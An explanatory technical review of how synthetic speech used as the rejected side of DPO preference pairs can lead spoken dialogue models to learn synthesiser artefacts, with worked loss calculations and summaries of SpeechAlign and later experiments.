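# Synthetic speech as the rejected side of DPO preference pairs, and the risk of learning the synthesiser's artefacts

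## What preference pairs, DPO and synthetic speech are

A spoken dialogue model is an AI system that takes in speech and answers in speech. Developers first train such models to imitate large collections of conversation, and then often train them on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two spoken replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected (the negative). This training adjusts the model to favour the chosen reply. A common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which was used on text models before speech models.

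Many of the replies come from text-to-speech systems (TTS, or synthesisers), which turn written text into audio. A developer who wants a model to sound warm can synthesise a sentence warmly, synthesise it again flatly, and mark the flat version as rejected. But the two clips may also differ in ways unrelated to warmth. One may be louder, start later or have a faint buzz. DPO compares whole clips, so if the rejected clip has the buzz, a model can do well on the comparison by avoiding the buzz.

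### From sound to audio tokens

*WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, divides them into two families. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The transcription step discards everything except the words. An end-to-end model works on a representation of the sound itself, so the user's tone can affect the reply. In the survey's example, a user says that a phone won't turn on and asks what to do. The model talks about buying a new phone if the user sounds cheerful, but offers sympathy and the repair procedure if the user sounds sad.

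Most end-to-end systems use a neural codec to convert sound into audio tokens, discrete codes that each stand for a short slice of sound. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) describes the codec's three parts. An encoder compresses the waveform, a quantiser replaces each compressed slice with the nearest entry in a learned list (a codebook), and a decoder rebuilds the sound from those entries. A single entry per slice gives poor sound, so codecs usually stack several codebooks. The first gives a rough approximation, and each later one encodes what the earlier ones missed.

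Mimi, the codec behind the dialogue model Moshi, divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and represents each frame with eight codes (Lu, Wang and colleagues, *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2026). Ten seconds of speech therefore become 125 frames, or 1,000 tokens. The dialogue model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) also uses Mimi, unchanged.

To answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the conversation and the tokens it has already produced. It picks one, appends it and repeats, and the codec's decoder turns the audio tokens into a waveform. Many models also produce a stream of text. *DiffuPlex* (2026), for instance, builds on a Moshi-style model with one text stream and eight audio codebooks for the assistant, plus eight more for the user.

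Developers train codecs mainly to reproduce the input faithfully, so the eight codes have to contain everything the decoder needs to rebuild the recording, including the hum of the room. *What Makes Codec Tokens Effective for Target Speaker Extraction?* (2026) describes the tokens of standard codecs as a single representation of words, speaker, prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) and acoustic detail. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) adds background noise to the list.

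Mimi partly separates speech sounds from other acoustic detail. Its designers trained the first codebook to imitate WavLM, a model that learned speech patterns from unlabelled audio. Researchers usually call that codebook "semantic" and the other seven "acoustic". "Semantic" is an overstatement, since *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) found that imitating WavLM leads Mimi to encode speech sounds rather than meaning. Seven of every eight tokens also belong to the acoustic codebooks. If a speaker says the same sentence in the same way in a noisier room, the codec can produce a different token sequence, to which the model gives a different probability.

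### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to train a model on preference pairs without first training a separate reward model to score replies. Their loss is built on $\Delta(y)$, the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of a reply $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss compares this shift for the two replies of each pair:

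$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt. In spoken dialogue that is the conversation so far, including the user's audio.
- $y_w$ is the chosen reply and $y_l$ the rejected one ("w" for winner, "l" for loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
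- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. It supplies the baseline against which the loss measures change.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

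The formula comes from an older method that trains the model to maximise reward while staying close to the reference. This problem has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward of a reply as $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one reply to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both replies, so it cancels, leaving the loss above.

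Each training step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The push is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. With audio tokens, the logarithm of a reply's probability is a sum with one term per token, so ten seconds of Mimi codes gives 1,000 terms. The preference label applies to the whole sum and doesn't mark which tokens made the reply better, so the model can learn a synthesis artefact as part of the preference.

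For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on how training changes the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the chosen reply's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected one's by 15, the gap grows by 20 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss also falls to 0.13 if the chosen reply's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. Both can fall in practice. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a small text model with standard DPO and measured a fall of 11.90 for chosen replies and 26.35 for rejected ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers on the same effect. Much of what DPO does can therefore be to move the model away from the rejected replies, so it matters what those replies are made of.

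In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the DPO loss to speech with little change. Their prompt is the conversation history and a sample of the voice to use. For models that speak in short blocks while still listening, they sum the blocks' log-probabilities and apply one label to the whole turn.

### Conditioned and unconditioned speech

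Suppose a user says, "They called this morning. I didn't get the job," and the assistant's written reply is "I'm sorry. Do you want to talk about it?" In unconditioned (or unconditional) TTS, the synthesiser receives only the reply and a voice to imitate, so it will probably read the reply in an even, pleasant tone. In conditioned TTS, it also receives some extra input, such as the user's turn, which would allow it to slow down and soften. The extra input can also be an emotion label, a written style instruction or a mark on the word to stress.

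Researchers are working on speech synthesis conditioned on the preceding dialogue. In the *ISCSLP 2026 CoT-TTS Challenge* (2026), systems receive a transcript of the preceding turns, a target sentence and a voice sample, and must infer the emotion, tone and rhythm. The test dialogues come from films and from television and radio drama, where the target sentence alone seldom determines how it should be spoken. *COT-TTS* (2026) describes a system that takes the preceding turns as audio.

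Dialogue history and style instructions both change how a synthesiser delivers a line. For *PromptTTSD* (2026), researchers wrote 50 emotional dialogues with 300 utterances and ran the same synthesiser with and without the dialogue history, and with and without style instructions. An AI judge, Gemini Flash 3.8, then assessed whether each utterance, heard by itself, matched a description of the intended style. History raised the share of matches, and instructions raised it further, to 85.7%. Because the judge assessed only style, this result doesn't show whether the conditioned clips were also cleaner, longer or louder than the unconditioned ones, which is the important question for anyone who turns the two versions into a preference pair.

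### Why developers synthesise the rejected reply

Human comparisons of audio are expensive. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked 94 people to rate pairs of chatbot replies, half of them reading and half listening. A listening trial took 136 seconds on average, against 79 for reading, because listeners can't skim a recording. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, one listener's ratings reached only 0.31, and averaging the ratings of about nine listeners raised this to 0.81. At that pace, having nine listeners rate each of the 165,700 pairs that Arora and colleagues trained on would take about 56,000 hours. This would cost some $676,000 at the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid.

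Synthesis avoids this cost. It also gives the developer control that recordings do not, because the text can stay fixed while the delivery varies. When both clips in a pair have identical words, the model cannot learn from them to prefer certain words. Recorded conversations also contain plenty of fitting replies but few deliberately cold ones to use as negatives, whereas a synthesiser can produce as many of these as the developer needs.

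In *EchoChat*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge whether a spoken reply suits the user's emotional state. They made the mismatched negatives by having the synthesiser Qwen3-TTS speak in various other emotional styles. The positives came from their own dialogue collection, which they built with several synthesis strategies and strict filtering, so the two sides may not have shared a synthesiser or a filter.

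*Empathy Omni* (2025) used synthesised emotional dialogue because annotation at scale was too expensive, and mixed in real emotional speech to keep the model from overfitting to synthetic patterns. The most general warning comes from a systematic review, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that synthetic preferences "risk overfitting to structural biases in training data rather than perceptual quality" and suggests regular checks against human judgement. Of about 500 papers, the review found only 30, or 6%, that applied preference learning to audio. Half of these dealt with analysing emotion, and nine with generating audio. Four built their preferences synthetically, and none of those four released the data.

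The count is somewhat low and old because the reviewers searched in March 2025, did not use "speech" as a search term, and included preprints only if they were in the most cited fifth. They based the warning on their reading of the literature, not on an experiment.

### Shortcuts and acoustic artefacts

The review's "structural biases" are part of the wider problem of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. In a preference data set, a shortcut is a cue that predicts which reply is labelled as chosen but is not the quality the label is meant to reflect. An acoustic artefact is a trace that the synthesiser, codec or recording equipment leaves in the audio, unrelated to what the speaker says or how they mean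 it. An artefact becomes a shortcut when it appears more often on one side of the pairs than on the other.

The best evidence on such cues comes from research on detecting fake speech. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), Negroni, Wang and colleagues trained separate detectors for five known flaws: inconsistent pitch, over-smooth spectra, damaged phase, uneven energy, and the faint tones that neural waveform generators add. So that each detector would learn only its own flaw, they artificially added that flaw to real recordings. Matched preference pairs follow the same logic, since their two sides differ only in the quality the developer wants to teach.

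Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, distinguish three kinds of cue: marks left by synthesis, side effects of a particular production pipeline (such as how much silence it puts around the speech), and effects of the transmission channel. A fake-speech detector should use only the first kind. All three are irrelevant to a dialogue model that is supposed to learn empathy.

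Silence had the worst effect. When Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of fake clips, one detector's error cost rose by 44 to 66 times its original value, though the speech itself was unchanged. They also found that adding training data with the same bias strengthened the unwanted association, which is evidence against the idea that unlimited synthetic pairs will average the problem away.

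For preference pairs, these are the main candidates:

| Cue | How the two sides come to differ |
|---|---|
| Loudness | One pipeline evens out the level and the other leaves it alone |
| Silence at the edges | A synthesiser trims or pads its output; a recording begins with a breath or room sound |
| Duration | One version speaks more slowly, pauses longer or has more words |
| Pitch range | Neutral synthesis is flatter than expressive synthesis or human speech |
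| Background noise | Recordings contain a room and a microphone; synthetic speech often has neither |
| Codec traces | One side has gone through a codec or waveform generator more often |
| Voice identity | Different speakers, or different copies of one speaker, supply the two sides |

Duration, pitch range and loudness are harder to handle because they also convey emotions such as sadness and delight. Making them equal on both sides of a pair could remove the difference the model should learn.

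### Four ways to build a pair

The simplest design pairs a human recording with synthetic speech and labels the recording as preferred. SpeechAlign works this way, according to the 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, and if the aim is natural-sounding speech, it is reasonable to train against the synthesiser's flaws. But every cue in the table can differ between the two sides at once, and the preferred side carries the microphone's effects on the sound.

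A developer can instead synthesise both replies and withhold the condition from one. The reviewers found this pattern in Emo-DPO and OpenOmni, which pair speech in the target emotion, as the preferred reply, with speech in a neutral or other emotion. The two replies have the same words and may have the same voice, but they differ in delivery and in whatever else the condition changes in the synthesiser's output.

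The third design uses the same synthesiser, voice and settings on both sides, and only the text differs. The 2026 listening study by Broukhim and colleagues did this with the open-source synthesiser Kokoro. Most artefacts then occur equally in chosen and rejected replies, so they cannot predict the label. Duration still can, because a longer text makes a longer clip and listeners in the study rated longer replies higher. Labels taken from existing text comparisons also may not match listeners' preferences, since readers and listeners agreed on the better reply for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would give.

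Finally, the model in training can produce both replies itself. This on-policy sampling is closest to the original DPO method, in which Rafailov and colleagues drew both completions from the reference model. Arora and colleagues generate ten spoken versions of each written reply, score them automatically, and pair high scorers with low scorers. When the score measures sound, both versions in a pair have the same text. Because both come from the same model, an outside synthesiser's artefacts can't appear on only one side. But the difference between the two sides now depends on the automatic score, so any cue that affects the score also affects the labels.

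Filters can remove broken audio without making the two sides equal. *EmpDPO* (2026), which teaches a synthesiser to stress marked words, kept a pair only if both clips passed the same limits on intelligibility, predicted sound quality, likeness to the target voice and distortion. The quality threshold was 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a chosen clip at 4.5 and a rejected clip at 2.1 would both pass it.

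## How a synthesiser's artefacts enter the DPO loss

Suppose both clips in a pair have the same words and the same voice, and both have passed a quality filter. The rejected clip still has a buzz from start to finish, too faint for a listener judging warmth to mention. The buzz affects most of the clip's tokens, and the DPO loss includes every token.

### A worked pair

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. The chosen reply lasts 6 seconds. At 12.5 frames per second and eight codes per frame, it has 75 frames and 600 tokens. The rejected clip is the same length, so the two sets of tokens line up position by position.

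Say that 40 positions carry the intended delivery, such as a softened "sorry" and the pause after it, and the other 560 carry a trace of the buzz. At every position, training shifts the log-probability of the chosen token relative to that of the rejected one. Let this shift be 0.05 at each delivery position and 0.01 at each buzz position. Delivery then adds 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 to the gap between the two replies, and the buzz adds 560 × 0.01 = 5.6. With β = 0.1, the loss comes out as follows:

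| What the model has learned | Shift in the gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0.693 |
| Delivery alone | 2.0 | 0.598 |
| Artefact alone | 5.6 | 0.452 |
| Both | 7.6 | 0.384 |

A shift of 0.01 is tiny, equivalent to a token's probability rising from 0.200 to 0.202. Yet the artefact alone lowers the loss about two and a half times as much as delivery alone, because it can do so at fourteen times as many token positions.

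Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write out this sum and point out that every token's term gets the same multiplier β, but that the gradients can still differ because tokens share the network's parameters. This sharing probably makes the problem worse when an artefact is spread over the whole clip. A buzz is much the same in every frame, so one small adjustment, such as a slightly lower score for a few acoustic codes, can act at hundreds of positions. Softening "sorry" requires an adjustment that depends on the word and the conversation, and it acts at only a few positions.

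Text models show a milder version of the problem. In one data set, Saini and colleagues found that 69 token types, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting, made up 55.1% of all reply tokens. Fragments containing only these frequent tokens agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time, close to chance. When they left such tokens out of the sum, the trained model's win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 49.7% to 52.8%. These tokens mostly add noise because they appear about equally in chosen and rejected replies, whereas an artefact found mainly on one side pushes training in a consistent direction.

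Dividing each reply's sum by its number of tokens doesn't help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the loss that does this, which reduces the advantage of long replies. In the worked pair, however, it would divide both the 2.0 and the 5.6 by 600, leaving their ratio unchanged.

### Identical openings cancel, but later tokens don't

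Some tokens drop out of the loss altogether. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of the token at position $t$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens, and let $t_0$ be the first position at which the two replies differ. Then

$$\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)=\sum_{t\ge t_0}\delta_t^{\,w}-\sum_{t\ge t_0}\delta_t^{\,l}$$

Before $t_0$, both replies have the same prompt and the same tokens, so the model gives each token the same probability in both, and the two terms cancel. If the first two seconds of both clips consist of the same tokens, 200 of the 600 tokens have no effect on the loss.

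From $t_0$ onward, this argument fails even where the tokens match again, because the tokens before them now differ. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives both halves of this result for text models that fill in structured records, where the chosen and rejected versions may differ by a single label. After that label, the brackets and field names are the same on both sides but still receive part of the update, which the paper calls gradient dilution. The tokens that decided whether a record was correct made up 20.0% and 13.4% of the total in the paper's two data sets, compared with 6.7% for the delivery tokens in the worked pair.

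A speech model's internal state can also keep diverging after a small change. Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Preference Post-Training of Continuous Autoregressive Speech Language Models*, changed one short slice of generated audio, let the model continue, and compared its later internal states with those of the original run. The distance between them kept growing in text-to-speech, but in noise removal it shrank after an initial rise. Their models use continuous values instead of discrete codes, but they also generate each slice from the earlier ones.

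Cancellation therefore offers little protection for synthetic pairs by default, because it requires identical codes. A synthesiser that samples its output will seldom produce the same codes twice, even for the same words in the same voice, and one different code in the first frame is enough to end the cancellation.

A developer can, however, make the two sides share tokens, which then cancel in the DPO loss. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small text model trained to rewrite sentences in the manner of fictional characters, writing out its reasoning before each line. Zhu made the rejected lines by removing the character's typical vocabulary from the instructions, much as a speech developer withholds the condition from a synthesiser. This also changed the reasoning, so the model could tell the two sides apart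 by the reasoning alone. Zhu then copied the chosen reply's reasoning into the rejected one, so that the reasoning cancelled and only the finished lines counted. In speech, a synthesiser could continue both versions from the same opening tokens, which would keep artefacts out of the comparison until the versions diverge.

Matched pairs remove shortcuts, but their similarity makes training more likely to lower the probability of both replies. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that the more tokens two replies share, the more their gradients tend to point the same way, which is one reason this can happen.

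### How balance limits the artefact

The buzz need not always be on the rejected side. Consider a model that responds to the artefact and nothing else, and let $m$ be the margin (β times the gap) by which it favours the clean clip. The artefact is on the rejected side in a share $q$ of the pairs and on the chosen side in the rest. The average loss is

$$L(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

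Its slope is $\sigma(m)-q$, which is zero when $\sigma(m)=q$. The best margin is therefore

$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

| Share $q$ with the artefact on the rejected side | Best margin | Gap in log-probability at β = 0.1 | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 0.056 |
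| 1 | unbounded | unbounded | approaches 0 |

At a share of 0.5, relying on the artefact does not lower the loss, but at a share of 1 it can keep lowering the loss for as long as training lasts. The 0.01 per token in the worked pair is not extreme. It gives a margin of 0.56, which minimises the loss when the share is about 0.64. At a share of 0.9, the loss would be lowest at almost 0.04 per token.

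The same expression appears in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which analyses training data with a fraction of wrong labels. For a model that responds only to the buzz, a pair with the buzz on the chosen side works like a wrong label. Without wrong labels, the DPO gap has no finite resting point. IPO, an alternative loss, has one even with perfect labels, so it would limit but not remove the effect of a perfectly one-sided artefact on the model.

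Most artefacts occur in only some clips. Curci and colleagues give a formula for how well such a trait predicts the label when each side always comes from the same source. If the trait occurs at rate $p_c$ in chosen replies and $p_r$ in rejected ones, guessing from the trait alone is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p_c-p_r|$. Suppose 5% of the chosen clips buzz and 30% of the rejected ones do. The guess is right in only 62.5% of pairs, but the incentive to learn the buzz can still be strong, because pairs where both clips buzz, or neither does, contribute nothing to the artefact margin. Among the remaining 32% of pairs, the buzz is on the rejected side 89% of the time, and the best margin is 2.1.

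More pairs from the same two sources don't help, because the difference in rates comes from the sources themselves. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference data by origin, treats data in which the source fixes the label as a separate type. Curci and colleagues tested this arrangement in text, always taking the chosen reply from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. They trained a simple classifier on formatting features alone, such as bold type and hash marks, using replies to mathematics problems. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A speech data set with one synthesiser for all chosen clips and another for all rejected ones has the same structure.

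The share also has to be near 0.5 within each kind of conversation, not just across the whole data set. If the buzz were on the rejected side in sad conversations and on the chosen side in cheerful ones, the overall share could be 0.5. But the model has the conversation as its prompt, so it could still learn to avoid the buzz in sad conversations and favour it in cheerful ones.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for an irrelevant trait to get in, through correlation with the intended quality. For example, the chosen clip might be louder in pairs with a large difference in warmth and quieter in pairs with a small one, so that loudness averages out. The model soon ranks the large-difference pairs correctly by warmth, and DPO then gives them less weight. The remaining weight is mostly on pairs in which the chosen clip is quieter, so the model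 can learn to prefer quiet speech.

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good replies that differ only in the irrelevant trait, with the "chosen" label assigned at random. If the buzz was always on the rejected side, adding one tie per original pair lowers the share of pairs with the buzz on that side from 1 to 0.75, and the best margin for the artefact-only model falls from unbounded to 1.1. A model that can also recognise the delivery does better, because it can rank the original pairs by delivery while the ties push the artefact's part of the margin towards zero.

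Moya and colleagues tested ties on a small text model. Safe replies usually contained more emojis in the training data, and the test reversed this pattern. The model ranked 59.3% of the test pairs correctly after training with 500 randomly chosen ties, and 68.4% after training with the 500 ties on which it had shown the strongest preference. To build a tie, a developer has to alter the artefact without altering the quality. This is easy for a buzz, which can be mixed into a clean clip, but hard for duration, which is part of the delivery.

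### What the model ends up learning

Learning from an artefact can improve the dialogue model if the model has the same defect. For example, if the model sometimes buzzes, perhaps because it learned from synthetic speech, training against the buzz removes an audible defect. The developer has then improved sound quality while trying to teach empathy, and the main mistake would be to interpret that improvement as a gain in empathy.

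The model may also drift unintentionally, becoming louder, slower or less like the intended speaker, even as it improves in other ways. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained the synthesiser CosyVoice with DPO, using speech from a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, as the chosen side and CosyVoice's own output as the rejected side. CosyVoice's word error rate fell from 3.87% to 3.27% on one test set and from 4.27% to 2.60% on another, but its similarity to the target voice also fell on the first set, from 0.731 to 0.712. The experiment doesn't show which differences between the two synthesisers caused either change.

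In the worst case, the model doesn't learn the intended preference. DPO scales each pair's update by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, and in the worked pair, learning the artefact alone reduces it to 0.36. At a margin of 2.2 it is 0.1, and at 4.6 it is 0.01. Once the artefact has separated the two sides, little of the update remains to teach delivery.

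In two text experiments, DPO failed to teach the model what was intended. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, wanted a model to answer questions more accurately about documents it had already studied. The chosen replies were reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own answers. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Standard DPO did not improve accuracy. Yamamoto and Kawahara then reversed the labels of the style-only pairs and weighted those pairs by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all pairs with a real factual difference, and accuracy rose. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, for example, the weight is 2/3, so the two groups' effects on style cancel at the start of training.

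Curci and colleagues compared their fixed-source data with replies from many models, ranked by an AI judge. A one-billion-parameter model gained 4.80 points on average across four benchmarks with the judged data, and lost 0.14 points with the fixed-source data. Across their experiments, though, models trained on fixed-source pairs were much better at ranking their own training pairs. Drawing the replies from nine models, still without a judge, gave better average results than a single pair of sources for three of the four models tested. These results fit the shortcut explanation, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting cues and retrain, so they haven't shown that those cues caused the drop in scores.

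The training loss falls in all of these outcomes, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Shen and colleagues compared several training settings for a speech model, and the setting with the lowest preference loss didn't produce the best speech and reduced similarity to the target speaker.

### Negatives the model would never produce

A rejected clip from an outside synthesiser may contain sounds that the dialogue model would almost never generate. Training against them can lower the loss with hardly any effect on the model's speech. If training reduces a rejected token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-probability falls by 6.9. With β = 0.1, this change alone lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.406, although it affects the model's output only about one time in a million. Halving a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the output a quarter of the time, but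 lowers the loss only to 0.659.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient of the DPO loss for the raw score of each possible token at a given position. The gradient pushes a rejected token's score down in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so the push is close to its maximum when the model already gives that token almost no probability. The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalising a synthesiser's buzz that the model would almost never produce therefore mainly reinforces the speech it would have produced anyway, whether or not that speech was warm.

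Such negatives can still do harm, because the push against them acts on parameters that the model also uses for ordinary speech. The argument also applies less when only a few tokens are improbable, since the model can still learn something from the rest of the clip.

Fodeh and colleagues built their rejected records from mistakes their model had made, on the view that a model learns more from plausible failures than from arbitrary corruption. The evidence for this in speech is thin. In *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (2026), DPO on a fixed set of pairs did no better than imitating the best samples. Repeated rounds with fresh samples from the model gave the lowest failure rate, one in 78 attempts, but with wide error margins. Plausible negatives also have to carry the intended contrast, so a cold reply that the model might give is useful, but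 a random flaw in its audio isn't.

### Only what survives the tokeniser can be learned

DPO works on the codes that the dialogue model's tokeniser produces from the two clips, so an artefact that doesn't change the codes can't affect the loss. For example, the tokeniser discards a whistle above its frequency range, even if a listener would hear it clearly in the original file.

Vu and colleagues converted speech into CosyVoice's tokens and back into sound to measure how much was lost. The predicted quality score of human recordings rose from 4.07 to 4.35, close to the 4.36 of CosyVoice's own output, so the tokens mostly did not preserve whatever had lowered the recordings' score. The recordings also lost most of their advantage in intelligibility. Qwen3-TTS speech kept its advantage, with a word error rate of 2.7% before and 2.9% after, against 4.2% for CosyVoice. The two sources therefore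 gave CosyVoice quite different things to learn from, although both had started out more intelligible than its own output.

Other tokenisers, such as Mimi, keep more acoustic detail. When a sound lies almost midway between two codebook entries, a difference too small to hear can switch the code. Listening to the clips therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model can learn an artefact. A developer has to compare the chosen and rejected token sequences.

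## Recorded speech preferred over synthetic speech: SpeechAlign and later tests

Preference training for speech began with the simplest kind of pair, in which the recording is always chosen and the synthetic version always rejected. Any difference between recorded and synthetic speech that the tokeniser preserves therefore also separates chosen from rejected examples.

### SpeechAlign

*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses a mismatch between training and use in a two-stage synthesiser. The first model turns text into tokens from the first of eight codebooks. The second model uses those tokens and three seconds of the target voice to generate tokens for the other seven. During training, the second model receives first-codebook tokens from recordings, but in use it receives tokens generated by the first model.

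To compare the two kinds of token, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, fed both kinds to the first model and averaged its internal states over each clip. Plotted in two dimensions, recorded and generated speech formed two separate clusters. The second model also rebuilt speech less well from generated tokens. A speech recogniser got 7.2% of the words wrong in speech rebuilt from generated tokens, 5.9% in speech rebuilt from recorded tokens and 3.4% in the recordings themselves. Similarity to the target voice was 0.87 with generated tokens and 0.93 with recorded ones.

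SpeechAlign then built 50,000 preference pairs. The chosen side was the recording's first-codebook tokens, and the rejected side was the first model's own tokens for the same text. As a check, the same second model turned both sides of 100 pairs into sound, and listeners preferred the side from recordings. After each round of DPO, the improved model generated new rejected tokens for the next round. Later rounds combined the newest rejected tokens with those of the round before, giving 100,000 pairs.

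| Model | Word error rate | Voice similarity | Listeners' quality rating (1–5) | Listeners' voice rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.2% | 0.87 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Further imitation of the same recordings | 8.0% | 0.88 | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7% | 0.88 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 3.67 | 3.40 |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0% | 0.90 | 3.73 | 3.93 |
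| Recordings | 4.0% | – | 4.40 | 4.06 |

The second row is a control in which the model was trained only to imitate the chosen recordings. This made its word errors worse, so the gains came from contrasting chosen speech with rejected speech. The gains also carried over to speakers outside the training data, where the word error rate fell from 8.8% to 7.9% over three rounds. After training, the two clusters had merged.

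A fourth round made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that by then the rejected tokens were too similar to the recordings for the model to learn much from them. They also think the first round helped little because the two sides of each pair were too different. Raising the number of pairs from 50,000 to 250,000 did not help further.

Two features of the experiment limited the harm that artefacts could do. First, the DPO loss covered only the first codebook. The codec, SpeechTokenizer, sorts different kinds of information into different codebooks, so the loss probably excluded much of the information about the room and microphone. Second, the model itself generated the rejected speech, and the aim was to make its speech sound natural, so it was meant to learn to avoid its own flaws.

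### Recordings against ranked samples

In *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this design with pairs in which both sides were synthetic. They used a synthesiser with 1.15 billion parameters, trained on 55,000 hours of English speech. It predicts all eight codes of every frame, so its DPO loss includes the acoustic detail that SpeechAlign's loss left out. They generated ten versions of each sentence. In one set of pairs, they used the recording as the chosen side and a random synthetic version as the rejected side. For the other set, they ranked the ten versions by similarity to the target voice, then took the chosen side from the top fifth and the rejected side from the bottom fifth.

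The ranked samples gave better results on word errors, voice similarity and predicted sound quality, and still did when the experimenters changed β from 0.1 to 1 or 0.01. With recordings as the chosen side, the model ranked 99.9% of the pairs correctly after 20 of the about 350 updates in a full pass through the data. It had seen less than 6% of the pairs by then, so it had presumably learned a general difference between recordings and its own output. Tian and colleagues call this difference "trivial" and think it makes the model less likely to explore features that would improve its speech.

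Their scores also cast doubt on labelling the recording as the better clip in every pair. Before any preference training, the synthesiser averaged 0.635 on voice similarity and the recordings averaged 0.625, so by that measure the label would be wrong for a good share of the pairs. The recordings still had far fewer word errors, at 1.8% against 4.5%.

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025), in *Koel-TTS*, repeated the test with a worse rejected side. They generated six versions of each sentence and rejected the lowest-ranked one, which should have given the model plenty of real faults to learn from. The preference loss fell almost to zero within a few hundred updates. At their usual settings, with β at 0.01, the character error rate then rose above 90%, so the speech was no longer intelligible. The same settings had worked well with generated speech on both sides. A β of 1, a lower learning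 rate and early stopping prevented the collapse, but the gain was small:

| Pairs used for DPO | Character error rate | Word error rate | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92% | 3.02% | 0.712 |
| Recording over worst of six samples, retuned | 1.58% | 2.88% | 0.710 |
| Best over worst of six samples | 0.67% | 1.48% | 0.737 |

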